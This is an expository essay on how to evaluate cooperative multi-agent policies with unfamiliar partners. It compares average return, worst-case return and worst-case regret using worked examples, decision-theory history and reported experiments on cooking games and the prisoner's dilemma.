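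The two measures also respond differently to how a game awards points. Doubling every reward earned with one partner doubles the regret with that partner but doesn't change the ratio. Adding a fixed bonus changes the ratio but not the regret. The earlier bonus of 80 points with partner 3 would raise Y's lowest ratio from 0.25 to 0.75, above X's 0.50. A ratio therefore makes sense only if a score of zero has a real meaning, such as no soup delivered.

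*Procurement without Priors* (2025), which defends the ratio because it does not depend on scale, describes how the worst-case versions of return, ratio and regret fit together. In the notation used here, we choose a number λ and look for the policy with the highest value of

min over σ of [U(π, σ) − λ × U*(σ)]

This score equals worst-case return when λ = 0 and worst-case regret with the sign reversed when λ = 1. The policy whose lowest ratio is highest scores best when λ is set so that the highest attainable score is zero. If X, Y and Z are the only options, that λ is 0.5, which is X's lowest ratio.

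| λ | X | Y | Z | Equivalent measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12 | 5 | **20** | Worst-case return |
| 0.5 | **0** | −5 | −10 | Lowest ratio |
| 1 | −50 | **−25** | −60 | Worst-case regret |

How much a developer loses by optimising the wrong criterion depends on the problem. *The Best of Many Robustness Criteria in Decision Making* (Anunrojwong, Balseiro and Besbes, 2024) calculates this for a seller who knows only the mean and the upper limit of what buyers would pay. In the least favourable case, the pricing rule with the smallest worst-case regret reached 44% of the best possible worst-case ratio. The rule with the best worst-case ratio had a worst-case regret at most about 8% above the minimum, but its worst-case revenue could be as low as 68% of the best possible. A compromise rule reached at least 92% on all three criteria.

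When the seller knew only the lowest and highest amounts a buyer might pay, and not the mean, the best compromise guaranteed 58%. These percentages should not be expected to hold in a cooperative cooking game, but they give a reason to check how a policy chosen on one measure performs on the others before using it.

### Equal weights on a chosen list

The argument for average return is strong when the partner distribution is known, but developers seldom know it. A published average usually gives equal weight to the partners the tester happened to build. Villin and colleagues object that training on a fixed distribution secures the best return only for that distribution. If partner 2, instead of partner 1, turned up on 60% of shifts, X would earn 52.4 and Y 61, so Y would also be the better choice by average return.

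Near-duplicate partners on the list unintentionally change the weights in the average. Adding a second copy of partner 2 to the test lowers X's average from 54 to 53 and raises Y's from 51.7 to 57.5, which reverses their order. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) calls this problem redundancy and proposes Nash averaging, which treats the choice of tasks as a game between the systems and the tests and calculates weights that adjust for repeated entries. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) notes that later extensions of the method to more general games do not always protect against repeated entries.

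*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that Nash averaging leaves no way to give important tasks more weight, because copies of a task don't affect the score, and that it may assess systems on only a few of the available tasks. If partner 2 appears twice because such partners are twice as common, an average should reflect that.

Repeating a partner doesn't change worst-case regret, but leaving one out can. If the tester had left out partner 2, X's worst-case regret would have been 8 instead of 50, and X would have ranked above Y, whose figure would have stayed at 25. A defender of averages can fairly reply that worst-case regret still depends on the tester's judgement about which partners to include, and that taking the maximum can let a single inclusion decide the result.

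The choice of partners can matter more than the choice among these formulas. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games*, Hui, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared six methods on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a top score of 25 in which players see everyone's cards but their own. OBL had the highest average of the six (23.8) with partners from other runs of the same method, but the lowest (3.8) with 40 partners trained by other methods. Hui and colleagues concede that those 40 cannot represent every possible unfamiliar partner, and that the results may be biased.

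## The case for worst-case return

An average lets good results with some partners offset bad results with others, but some failures are too serious to offset. Villin and colleagues recommend judging a policy by its lowest return when a developer cannot accept a return below a certain threshold. Their example is surgery, where the aim is to minimize casualties. A robot that works very well with nine surgeons could have a high average return even if it harms patients when it works with a tenth.

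Suppose the invented policies X, Y and Z control such a robot, and a return below 10 means serious harm to the patient. Y has the lowest worst-case regret of the three, but it is unsafe because it scores only 5 with partner 3. A developer would not see this failure in Y's worst-case regret, which comes from the other two partners, or in its average return of 51.7, but would see it in Y's worst-case return of 5.

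A threshold of 10 gives no reason to prefer Z's lowest return of 20 to X's 12, because both are above it. Ranking policies by their lowest return makes more sense when the exact threshold is unknown, or when every extra point matters for the worst-served partner. The return is also a mean over many episodes, so a lowest return of 12 does not rule out single operations that score below 10. A developer who wants to limit those could give a reward of 1 for each operation that stays above the threshold and 0 otherwise. The worst-case return would then be the probability of a safe operation with the worst partner.

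Worst-case return also takes less computation than worst-case regret because it does not require U*, which Villin and colleagues used 10 million training steps per scenario to estimate. For a two-player kitchen with ten partners and self-play, that comes to 110 million steps, nearly three times the 40 million they allowed for training each policy they tested. Researchers can reuse the estimates for every policy they test, but they need new ones whenever they add a partner. To calculate worst-case return, they only have to run the test episodes and take the lowest mean return.

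### Wald's maximin

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option with the best worst result. Abraham Wald introduced it to statistics, outlining it in 1939 and developing it fully in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950). He considered a statistician who has to choose a procedure for making decisions from data without knowing which probability distribution produced the data. Under each possible distribution, a procedure has a risk, which is the expected loss from wrong decisions plus the cost of collecting observations. Wald proposed choosing the procedure whose largest risk is smallest. His rule is called minimax because it uses losses, and it becomes maximin when returns replace losses.

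Wald thought the rule reasonable when the probabilities of the different possibilities do not exist or the statistician does not know them. Developers working on ad hoc teamwork are often in this position.

By 1945 Wald had connected the rule to game theory, describing the decision as a game in which an imaginary player called Nature chooses the true distribution and the statistician chooses the procedure. He admitted that Nature can hardly be said to want to cause losses, but thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if it did. The economist Kenneth Arrow objected in 1951 that a real opponent has a motive to reduce a player's gains and Nature has none. In *Wald's Mighty Maximin*, Sniedovich contrasts this objection with a later defence by the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, who treat the hostile player purely as a device for calculating how badly a decision rule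 could perform. Sniedovich replies that a list of these lower limits on performance does not settle which rule is best.

### The worst-case partner distribution

In ad hoc teamwork, Nature chooses the partner distribution β, and its aim is to make the policy's expected return as low as possible. If Nature already knows the policy, it gains nothing by mixing partners. The expected return is a weighted average of the policy's returns in the separate scenarios, and a weighted average cannot be lower than the lowest number in it. X, for example, scores 100, 50 and 12, so no mixture of the three partners can bring its expected return below 12. Nature reaches 12 by choosing partner 3 every time. In symbols,

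min over β of U(π, β) = U_min(π, Σ)

Mixing matters when Nature chooses without knowing the policy. Villin and colleagues model the problem this way because the developer does not know which partners are common, and the mix of partners in the world does not depend on the developer's choice of policy.

In the task with two objects, partner 1 always takes the first object and partner 2 always takes the second, and the tested policy succeeds only if it takes the object its partner leaves. Leaving self-play aside, suppose a success is now worth 3 points with partner 1 and 1 point with partner 2.

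| Tested policy | Return with partner 1 | Return with partner 2 | Worst-case return | Worst-case regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always takes the first object | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Always takes the second object | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Takes the first with probability ¾ | 0.75 | 0.75 | **0.75** | 2.25 |
| Takes the first with probability ¼ | 2.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | **0.75** |

If neither side can randomize, the result depends on who moves first. A developer who commits first gets 0, because Nature picks the partner that takes the same object. If Nature commits first, it picks partner 2, and the developer gets 1.

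Randomizing closes this gap. A policy that takes the first object with probability ¾ earns 0.75 on average with either partner, and so with any mixture of them. Nature can choose partner 1 with probability ¼ and partner 2 with probability ¾. Taking the first object then earns ¾ × 1 on average and taking the second earns ¼ × 3, so every policy earns 0.75. The developer can guarantee 0.75 and Nature can prevent anything higher, so the value of the game is 0.75. Nature's probabilities form the worst-case partner distribution, which Wald called the least favourable distribution.

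Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that such a value exists for a single agent facing a finite set of environments, and Villin and colleagues carry the proof over to partners. It has three steps:

1. In a finite game of fixed length, there are only finitely many deterministic policies, which always choose the same action after the same observations. Any policy that uses chance is equivalent to drawing one deterministic policy *d* at the start, with some probability φ(*d*), and following it throughout.
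2. The expected return is therefore the sum of φ(*d*) × β(σ) × U(*d*, σ) over all deterministic policies and all scenarios. This sum is bilinear: with β fixed it is linear in the developer's probabilities φ, and with φ fixed it is linear in Nature's probabilities β.
3. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 covers games of exactly this form. It gives

max over π of min over β of U(π, β) = min over β of max over π of U(π, β)

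The policy that solves the game has the highest worst-case return of any policy. No mixture of the same partners can give it a lower expected return than the worst-case distribution does. Even a developer who knew that distribution in advance could not find a policy with a higher expected return under it.

However, knowing the worst-case distribution is not enough to find this policy. All four policies in the table earn 0.75 under Nature's mixture, so all four are best responses to it, but only one guarantees 0.75 with each partner. Androulakis and Dimitrakakis (2014), in *Generalised Entropy MDPs and Minimax Regret*, call such policies equalising. The returns have to be equal only across the partners in Nature's mixture, and may be higher with any other partner.

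The second step of the proof fails for self-play. Two copies that each take the first object half the time succeed in half of their attempts, but the bilinear formula gives 0 because neither deterministic policy ever succeeds with a copy of itself. Villin and colleagues do not address this in their proof, although they recognise the difficulty when they discuss training, where they replace the other copies with slightly older versions of the policy that act as fixed partners. The floor still holds, since an average cannot fall below its lowest entry, but with self-play included the proof no longer shows that Nature has a mixture that limits every policy to that floor.

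The same reasoning applies to regret, because a policy's mean regret is also linear in both sets of probabilities. The game in which Nature tries to maximise regret therefore has a value too, and its solution puts a ceiling on mean regret. In the table, that ceiling is 0.75, and the policy that achieves it takes the first object with probability ¼. Nature's worst mixture happens to be the same for both measures in this example, but maximin mostly prepares the policy for partner 2, with whom there is little to earn, while minimax regret mostly prepares it for partner 1, with whom there is more to lose.

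### A partner with whom every policy scores zero

Maximin is uninformative when some partner makes success impossible. Suppose the test of X, Y and Z gains a fourth partner that ruins every attempt, so every policy scores 0 with it. The worst-case returns of 12, 5 and 20 all become 0, which leaves the three policies tied. Their worst-case regrets stay at 50, 25 and 60, because no policy could have scored higher with the new partner.

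The effect on training is worse, because Nature's best choice is to send the fourth partner every time. The return is then 0 whatever the policy does, so it provides no evidence that one action is better than another, and the policy learns nothing. Kleine Buening and colleagues call such solutions absurd and therefore concentrate on regret.

Villin and colleagues defend worst-case return by restricting which partners are allowed. They call a population of partners non-degenerative if, in every scenario it can produce, at least two policies have different returns. The policy with the lower return then has some regret, so the condition excludes exactly the scenarios in which every policy has zero regret. They consider this condition realistic for cooperative tasks, where a reasonable teammate rarely cancels out everything the other players do.

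The condition removes the exact tie by guaranteeing that some policy scores better than another with each partner, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find the better one. If making a soup takes a long series of correct actions, an untrained policy could score 0 with a difficult partner in millions of slightly different attempts.

### When a partner is merely weak

The condition sets no minimum size for the difference in returns, so a very small difference can decide the ranking. An example that Arrow used against Wald's rule applies equally well to partners. Policy A scores 100 with partner 1 and 0 with partner 2, while policy B scores 1 with each. The two policies score differently with both partners, so the condition holds. Maximin still chooses B, giving up 99 points with partner 1 to gain 1 point with partner 2.

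Randomising does not help here. If the developer used A with probability q and B otherwise, the return with partner 2 would be 1 − q, so any use of A lowers the worst-case return. This makes Arrow's example a stronger objection to maximin than Sniedovich's example with four options and ten scenarios. One of Sniedovich's options yields 3 in every scenario. Each of the other three yields between 0 and 2 in one scenario and at least 100 in the remaining nine, for an average of about 450. If the decision-maker must settle on a single option, the maximin choice is the constant 3. But choosing among the other three with equal probability gives an expected payoff of at least 234 in every scenario. Policies in ad hoc teamwork can randomise like this, so maximin would not lead to the constant 3. Maximin leads to poor choices mainly when one partner limits what every policy can achieve.

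A weak partner can also hide improvements with other partners. A policy C that recognises its partner early in the episode might score 100 with partner 1 and 1 with partner 2. C is never worse than B and is far better with partner 1, yet both have a worst-case return of 1. In Wald's theory, a procedure is admissible if no other is at least as good everywhere and better somewhere. B is inadmissible once C is available, so a developer who considered only admissible policies would choose C over B. Admissibility does not help the developer choose between A and B, because each does better than the other with one partner.

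In the three-round prisoner's dilemma, the weak partner is the one that always defects. It meets the condition because returns with it range from 0 to 3, so no policy can have a worst-case return above 3. To reach 3, a policy must defect in the first round and keep defecting as long as its partner does. Two copies of such a policy therefore defect throughout, so any policy with the best possible worst-case return in this test has the same self-play regret, 9, as one that always defects. Villin and colleagues' maximin training produced a policy that mostly defects, although the same approach worked well in their kitchens.

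The statisticians Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann proposed a compromise in 1952. The decision-maker finds the best available guarantee, accepts a slightly weaker one, and then seeks the best average under a guessed distribution without going below that weaker guarantee. In Arrow's example, a developer willing to let the worst-case return drop from 1 to 0.9 could use A one time in ten, which would raise the return with partner 1 from 1 to 10.9. The developer has to decide how much of the guarantee to give up and guess how common each partner is, although maximin was meant to make that guess unnecessary.

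## The case for worst-case regret

Leonard Savage introduced minimax regret in a 1951 review of Wald's *Statistical Decision Functions*. *From Wald to Savage* (Giocoli, 2011) describes how Savage kept Wald's rule of limiting the worst result but measured each result by how far it fell short of the best one possible in the same state of the world. He called this shortfall the loss, and began calling it the regret only in 1954, rather half-heartedly.

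Savage complained that Wald had not separated this loss from negative income (earnings with the sign reversed). The two are equal only if the best achievable income is zero in every state. Otherwise, minimising the largest negative income amounts to maximin, which Savage considered "ultra-pessimistic". He also thought it could lead to the absurd result that no amount of evidence would make the decision-maker act differently than in complete ignorance.

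Arrow's example illustrates both complaints. Policy A scores 100 with partner 1 and 0 with partner 2, policy B scores 1 with each, and maximin chooses B. The best achievable returns are 100 and 1, so A has a worst-case regret of 1 and B has one of 99. Suppose a third policy loses half a point finding out who its partner is and then plays accordingly, scoring 99.5 with partner 1 and 0.5 with partner 2. Maximin still chooses B, because 0.5 is less than 1, so the information is worthless under that rule. The third policy's regret is 0.5 with both partners, which gives it the lowest worst-case regret of the three.

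Regret does not always avoid the second problem. Some decision problems exist in which minimising worst-case regret makes evidence worthless and maximin does not.

### Milnor's conditions

In *Games Against Nature* (1951), the mathematician John Milnor compared rules of this kind by the axioms they satisfy, and he published the results more widely in 1954. Several of the axioms concern what should happen to a ranking when the table of results changes. Three of them distinguish between the measures discussed here.

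| Change to the table | Average return | Worst-case return | Worst-case regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every policy gains the same number of points with one partner | Same order | Order can change | Same order |
| One partner appears twice | Order can change | Same order | Same order |
| A new policy joins the comparison | Same order | Same order | Order can change |

The earlier example with the invented policies X, Y and Z showed the first two effects, when partner 3 earned a bonus of 80 points and when partner 2 appeared twice. The last row applies when the benchmark is the best of the listed policies. This matters because researchers have to estimate U* from the policies they can find.

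Anyone who wants a ranking to ignore both unavoidable differences between partners and accidental repetition therefore has a reason to use worst-case regret. However, Milnor assumed that the same outcomes were possible in every state. Puppe and Schlag (2006) dropped this assumption and found that his axioms still lead to maximin if the ranges of payoffs overlap. If payoffs in some states are always lower than in all the others, ignoring those states is also consistent with the axioms. Puppe and Schlag report a similar dependence for minimax regret, so the axioms alone may not determine how much a very weak partner should count.

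### A limit that holds for every mix of partners

Suppose a developer has measured a policy's regret with each partner but does not know how often each one will turn up. With partner distribution β, the policy's expected regret is

L(π, β) = sum over all σ of β(σ) × R(π, σ) ≤ R_max(π, Σ)

The inequality holds because no regret in the sum exceeds R_max and the probabilities add up to 1. This is the main reason to read a lower R_max as a sign of robustness, because R_max caps the policy's average regret for any mix of the tested partners.

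A developer who knows U* for each partner can use worst-case regret to calculate a guaranteed minimum average return. In the warehouse where partner 1 appears on 60% of shifts and the other two on 20% each, the best achievable returns average 84. Y has a worst-case regret of 25, so it must average at least 59, and it actually averages 61. The same calculation gives X a minimum of only 34, although X actually averages 72.4.

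A low mean regret gives much weaker protection than a low worst-case regret. Regret is never negative, so the regret with any one partner is at most the mean times the number of partners. With 12 equally weighted partners, a mean regret of 10 is therefore compatible with a regret of 120 with one partner and zero with the others.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also divide expected regret into two parts. Let π_β be the policy with the highest expected return under β. Then

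L(π, β) = L(π_β, β) + [U(π_β, β) − U(π, β)]

The first term is the loss that remains even for a policy designed for this exact mix, because it still has to work out which partner it has met. The term in brackets is what the developer could have gained by knowing the mix in advance. Neither term can be negative, so each is at most R_max.

In the task with two objects, a policy that picks at random has a regret of 0.5 both with the partner that always takes the first object and with the one that always takes the second. If the two partners are equally common, every policy succeeds half the time, so the whole 0.5 is unavoidable. If only the first partner appears, a policy designed for it always succeeds, so the whole 0.5 comes from not knowing the mix of partners.

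The second term connects to Savage's defence of minimax regret. He thought that an individual doesn't need the rule, because an individual always has some opinion about how probable each state is, but that a group needs some such rule when its members' opinions differ. According to Giocoli, Savage recommended acting so that "the greatest violence done to anyone's opinion shall be as small as possible".

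For example, a hospital, a robot manufacturer and a regulator might each have a different guess about which surgeons the robot will work with, and each would prefer a policy designed for its own guess. If they agree on a policy with a worst-case regret of 25, each expects to lose at most 25 points per episode compared with the policy it would have chosen.

By 1961, Savage had lost faith in the minimax theory of statistics, calling it "an acknowledged failure" and arguing for decisions based on personal probabilities. The objection applies here too, because a developer with good records of which partners a policy meets gains little from a limit on regret that also covers mixes of partners those records rule out.

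A policy with zero worst-case regret is the best choice for every mix of partners, so the disagreement disappears. Wang and colleagues give this as a reason to train policies to minimize worst-case regret, though they accept that one with zero regret may not exist.

### Partners with whom success is impossible

A policy has positive regret with a partner only if some other policy would have done better with that partner. So partners with whom every policy earns the same return, such as the one described earlier that ruins every attempt, do not affect worst-case regret.

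The effect is also a matter of degree. If returns cannot be negative, regret with a partner cannot exceed U* for that partner. In the three-round prisoner's dilemma, a policy can score at most 3 points with a partner that always defects, so its regret with that partner is at most 3. That partner determined the maximin choice, but it can have only a small effect on worst-case regret.

The same property makes regret useful for designing training environments. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, wanted a program that designs mazes for training a navigating agent. Placing obstacles at random rarely produces anything like a maze, and a designer program rewarded whenever the agent does badly can wall off the goal. They therefore added a second agent and rewarded the designer with the second agent's return minus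 the first's. If the goal is unreachable, both agents get the same return, so the designer gets no reward. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, use the same property to choose which old mazes to replay.

Dennis and colleagues link the three kinds of maze design to the rules that Milnor compared. Random design corresponds to treating all states as equally probable, hostile design to Wald's maximin, and their own method to Savage's minimax regret. Villin and colleagues later applied minimax regret to partners, building on work by Kleine Buening and colleagues.

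Dennis and colleagues also prove when minimax regret is sure to select a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible. In terms of partners, their theorem needs three conditions:

- Every return counts clearly as either a success or a failure, and every success is higher than every failure.
- The gap between the lowest success and the highest failure is larger than the spread among successes and larger than the spread among failures.
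- At least one policy succeeds with every partner with whom any policy can succeed.

The proof starts with a policy that succeeds with every partner who allows success. With those partners, both the policy and the best response succeed, so the policy's regret is at most the spread among successes. With any other partner, both fail, so its regret is at most the spread among failures. Both spreads are smaller than the gap between successes and failures, so its worst-case regret is too. A policy that fails with a partner who allows success has a regret of at least that gap, so it cannot have the lowest worst-case regret.

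Average return has no such guarantee. In one of their examples, a return of 75 to 100 is a success. Policy A scores 75 in each of five situations, which we can treat as five partners. Five rival policies each score 100 with four of the partners and 0 with the other, which is a different partner for each rival. If the partners are equally common, A averages 75 and each rival averages 80. At least one rival also beats A under any other distribution of partners, because the mean of the five rivals' averages is always 80. A's worst-case regret is 25, while each rival's is 100.

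A policy that picks one of the five rivals at random before each episode has an expected return of 80 with every partner, so its worst-case regret is 20, lower than A's. But it fails completely in one episode out of five. If every episode has to succeed, the developer should give a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. A's regret is then 0, and the randomising policy's is 0.2.

The third condition is the hardest to meet in cooperative tasks, where partners may follow incompatible conventions. No policy succeeds every time with both partners in the two-object task, so the theorem does not apply there.

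### The prisoner's dilemma experiment

Villin and colleagues tested the measures on the three-round prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs used in the worked example. Their learning policies could respond to everything in earlier rounds. The game is small enough that they could calculate every return exactly, without simulating episodes.

The policies trained with nine partners. Four are the fixed partners from the worked example. Two others are "tat-for-tits", which open with cooperation or defection and then do the opposite of the other player's last move. Of the remaining three, one cooperates until the other player defects, one defects until the other player cooperates, and one chooses at random.

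These partners reward opposite behaviors. Always defecting earns the full 15 points with the tat-for-tit that opens with cooperation, because each defection makes it cooperate in the next round. Always cooperating with the same partner earns only 4, a regret of 11. The tit-for-tats, by contrast, mostly reward cooperation.

For the test, Villin and colleagues drew 512 new partners at random from the policies within a distance of ε = 0.5 of a training partner. To measure the distance between two policies, they added up the differences in the probability of each action in each situation and took the largest total. With only two actions, a distance below 0.5 means that the new partner's probability of cooperating differs from the training partner's by less than 0.25 in every situation. If the training partner always cooperates, for example, the new one might defect up to a quarter of the time.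 The test therefore measures how well the policies cope with moderate changes in their partners' play, but gives little evidence about how they would cope with entirely new strategies.

The table gives the scores of six policies, with the best in each column in bold. One policy came from maximin training, which shifted practice towards the scenarios with the lowest returns, and another from minimax-regret training, which shifted it towards those with the highest regret. The other four came from self-play, fictitious play, random choice and a best response to the fixed population.

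| Policy | Average return: training | Average return: test | Worst-case return: training | Worst-case return: test | Worst-case regret: training | Worst-case regret: test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximin | 7.69 | **8.34** | **3.00** | **3.00** | 9.00 | 9.00 |
| Minimax regret | 8.23 | 7.96 | 2.26 | 2.78 | **3.79** | **4.35** |
| Best response to population | **8.54** | 8.07 | 2.00 | 2.48 | 4.97 | 5.63 |
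| Fictitious play | 7.06 | 6.33 | 0.14 | 0.56 | 10.56 | 9.96 |
| Self-play | 7.25 | 6.49 | 0.47 | 0.86 | 10.19 | 9.65 |
| Random | 7.40 | 7.47 | 1.50 | 2.18 | 5.50 | 5.20 |

With the training partners, each of the first three policies scored best on the measure it was trained to optimize. Self-play and fictitious play did worse than random choice in all six columns. Villin and colleagues attribute this to conventions the policies had settled on. Their scores look like those of players that nearly always cooperate. Such players would have a worst-case return of 0 and a worst-case regret of 11 with the training partners.

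### What average return misses

The maximin policy has the highest average return with the test partners and the highest worst-case return, so a developer who looked only at those two numbers would have no reason to doubt it. But its worst-case regret is 9.00, more than twice the minimax-regret policy's 4.35. This regret occurs in self-play, where two copies of the maximin policy defect throughout and each earn 3 of a possible 12.

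This failure barely affects the average because self-play is only one of 513 equally weighted test scenarios. If the copies had earned 12 instead of 3, and nothing else had changed, the policy's average would have risen by less than 0.02. Self-play affects the training average much more because it is one of only ten scenarios. Leaving it out would raise the maximin policy's training average from 7.69 to 8.21. Part of the policy's rise from third place in training to first in the test is therefore probably due to self-play's smaller weight in the test average rather than to better play with new partners.

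Worst-case return misses the failure for a different reason. It counts the maximin policy's 3 points in self-play the same as the 3 points the policy earns with a partner that always defects, even though a policy could have earned more in self-play but not with the defector.

A developer who will deploy only one copy can ignore the 9 points lost in self-play and may then prefer the policy with the higher average. But that average is weaker evidence of good cooperation here than in the kitchen game, because a policy can raise it by exploiting cooperative partners.

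Villin and colleagues attribute the maximin policy's behavior to its training. The policy was paired with the partner that always defects so often that it stopped encountering cooperative partners and never learned how to respond to cooperation. This resembles Savage's complaint about rules that make evidence worthless, because the partner's first move is informative but the policy has no good response to it.

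When self-play is included, no policy can match the maximin policy's worst-case return and have a lower worst-case regret, because a policy that earns all 3 points with a partner that always defects also defects throughout with a copy of itself. The maximin policy could still improve its average return by learning to respond to partners that cooperate first.

With the test partners, average score and worst-case regret also rank the best response to the population and random choice differently. The best response has a higher average (8.07 compared with 7.47), but also a higher worst-case regret (5.63 compared with 5.20). In training, it did better on both measures. A player that chooses at random loses points with nearly every partner, but it never commits to a plan that a particular partner can defeat. The best response does commit to a plan, and some changes in its partners' play made it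 lose more points by doing so.

The comparison shows that average return can rise by 0.6 points without any reduction in the largest shortfall. The difference of 0.43 points is small, however, in a game where the best total is 15, and Villin and colleagues do not report how much the scores vary between training runs. It therefore does not show that random choice is the better policy, particularly since the best response also has the higher worst-case return.

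The minimax-regret policy reduced that shortfall with little loss in average return. Compared with the best response to the population, its average return in the test was 0.11 points lower and its worst-case regret was 1.28 points lower.

*Beyond Bayesian Nash* (2026) found a difference in worst-case regret where the results for average payoff were inconclusive. It studies contests between teams that hold different information, and compares a method based on minimax regret with a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, which relies on fixed probabilities for what the players don't know. Against three opponents, the regret-based method's worst-case regret was lower by 0.183, 0.146 and 0.155, with confidence intervals that exclude zero. The intervals for the difference in average payoff all included zero.

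Worst-case payoff also showed the same advantage, and worst-case regret did not distinguish the method from a maximin-style rival against any of the three opponents. The experiment therefore supports measuring worst cases more than it supports choosing regret over payoff.

### Equal worst-case regret, unequal policies

The maximum depends only on the worst scenario. Suppose the two-object task has a third partner, who announces which object it will take. A policy that uses the announcement can succeed with this partner every time. But the other two partners don't announce their choices, so no policy can have a worst-case regret below 0.5.

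| Tested policy | Silent partner, first object | Silent partner, second object | Partner who announces | Average return | Worst-case regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guesses, but listens to announcements | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| Always guesses | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both policies have the lowest possible worst-case regret, although the first is never worse than the second and is twice as successful with the third partner. A policy can therefore have the lowest possible worst-case regret even if its regret is that high with every partner. If one pair of partners makes a large regret unavoidable, such a policy can play poorly with everyone else too.

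*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) analyses this problem for training environments and calls it regret stagnation. Once the policy has reached the lowest possible worst-case regret, an opponent that maximises regret cannot increase it by presenting anything except the worst cases. In the example, it would keep sending the two silent partners, and the policy might never learn to listen.

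When policies have the same worst-case regret, a simple way to decide between them is to pick the one with the highest average return. This would favor the policy that listens, without weakening the protection against the worst case.

### When a large loss does little harm

The same number of points can matter more in one case than in another. Suppose two robots, P and Q, help nurses deliver supplies in a hospital, and a ward runs out of essential medicine if the return for a shift falls below 10.

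| | Fast nurse | Slow nurse | Average return | Worst-case return | Worst-case regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best achievable return | 200 | 15 | | | |
| P | 140 | 15 | 77.5 | **15** | 60 |
| Q | 190 | 3 | **96.5** | 3 | **12** |

P loses 60 points with the fast nurse, but the ward still gets far more than it needs. Q loses only 12 points with the slow nurse, but the ward runs out of medicine. Worst-case regret and average return both favour Q, while only worst-case return favours P.

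The theorem on success and failure does not rule out this choice, because its second condition fails. The successful returns range from 15 to 200, a spread of 185, but the lowest success is only 12 points above Q's failure. A developer can correct this by making the reward reflect the harm. With a penalty of 200 points for any shift in which the ward runs out, Q's return with the slow nurse falls to −197 and its worst-case regret rises to 212, while P's worst-case regret stays at 60.

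## Whether worst-case regret can be measured accurately

Villin and colleagues could calculate U* exactly in the prisoner's dilemma because the game is small. In the kitchen they had to estimate it, and any error in the estimate carries over into the regret. A policy's worst-case regret comes from a single scenario, so one bad estimate can determine its score.

### Estimating the best achievable return

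The usual estimate of U* is the mean return of a policy trained from scratch for that scenario alone. Villin and colleagues trained each of these policies for 10 million steps with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. U* is harder to estimate for self-play, because the copies of the policy can settle on a mediocre convention.

*JaxAHT* adds a second stage that pairs every trained best response with every partner, including those it never trained with, and takes the highest return achieved with each partner. In *ROTATE*, Wang and colleagues also raise an estimate whenever one of the methods under test beats it.

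The rules of a game sometimes show that an estimate of the best possible return is not too low. In the food-gathering game, a team can collect at most 100% of the food, and the best recorded return in *ROTATE* reaches that limit with 9 of the 13 test partners. The kitchen games have no limit close to the recorded returns. In Counter Circuit, the estimates range from 90.0 with a scripted cook that only plates and delivers soup to 213.1 with a partner trained by self-play, and the true values could be higher.

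Each of these estimates is a return that some real policy earned, so apart from noise it can be too low but not too high. The measured regret is therefore a lower limit on the true regret. A large value shows that a policy does badly with some partner, but the value may be small only because nobody has yet found a better way to work with that partner.

An upper limit on U* would also put an upper limit on regret, but the limits that are easy to calculate are loose. Cramped Room has one pot, and a soup takes 20 steps to cook, so an episode of 400 steps yields at most 20 soups, or 400 points. The highest estimate of U* that *ROTATE* reports for any partner in this layout is 262.2. If a policy scores 200 with that partner, its true regret is between about 62 and 200.

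### How the cost grows

The number of scenarios rises quickly with the number of players. If the developer has *n* partner policies for a game with *m* places, and copies of the tested policy fill at least one place, the number of scenarios is

(n + m − 1)! / [n! × (m − 1)!]

Under this formula, the same partner policy can fill several positions, and it doesn't matter which policy fills which position. With ten partner policies and 10 million steps per scenario, the total training required is as follows.

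| Players | Scenarios | Training steps to estimate U* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 11 | 110 million |
| 3 | 66 | 660 million |
| 4 | 286 | 2.9 billion |
| 9 | 43,758 | 438 billion |

Villin and colleagues suggest using rougher approximations of the best responses or only a sample of the scenarios. Sampling reduces computation, but it may leave out the scenario with the largest regret.

Faster software helps more in small games. *JaxAHT* reports completing 300 training runs of 3 million steps each on a single graphics processor in 126 minutes. Older software, which does one run after another, would take an estimated 202 hours. At the faster speed, the three-player case would take about an hour and a half and the nine-player case about six weeks. However, those runs used the food-gathering game. The kitchens in Melting Pot take longer to simulate because each cook sees an image.

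### How good trained best responses are

*JaxAHT* trained each best response for 10 million steps with its partner. Some policies trained for general teamwork still did better with a partner than any of the best responses had. *JaxAHT* attributes this to transfer. A policy trained with many partners has already learned skills that are useful with a new one, while a policy trained from scratch may struggle to learn from a single difficult partner.

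Longer training could explain part of the difference. The general policies trained for at least 30 million steps, three times as many as the best responses, although they had to divide those steps among many partners. Both used the same type of network, so network type is unlikely to be the cause. Training the best responses for the same number of steps would help to show how much of the difference is due to training length.

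At first sight, *ROTATE* reports something different. Its algorithm creates new training partners and trains a best response alongside each one. To check these co-trained responses, Wang and colleagues took five partners in each of two games and trained independent best responses for them, with twice as many steps. These are the mean returns in Counter Circuit:

| Training round that produced the partner | Co-trained response | Independent response | Difference |
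| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 107.2 | 109.0 | +1.8 |
| 6 | 113.4 | 136.8 | +23.4 |
| 7 | 178.4 | 149.3 | −29.1 |
| 12 | 116.1 | 117.5 | +1.4 |
| 18 | 130.3 | 137.3 | +7.0 |

The mean difference is only 0.9 points, and in the food-gathering game it is about 1% of the food. Wang and colleagues conclude that the co-trained responses contain some error but do not systematically underestimate U*.

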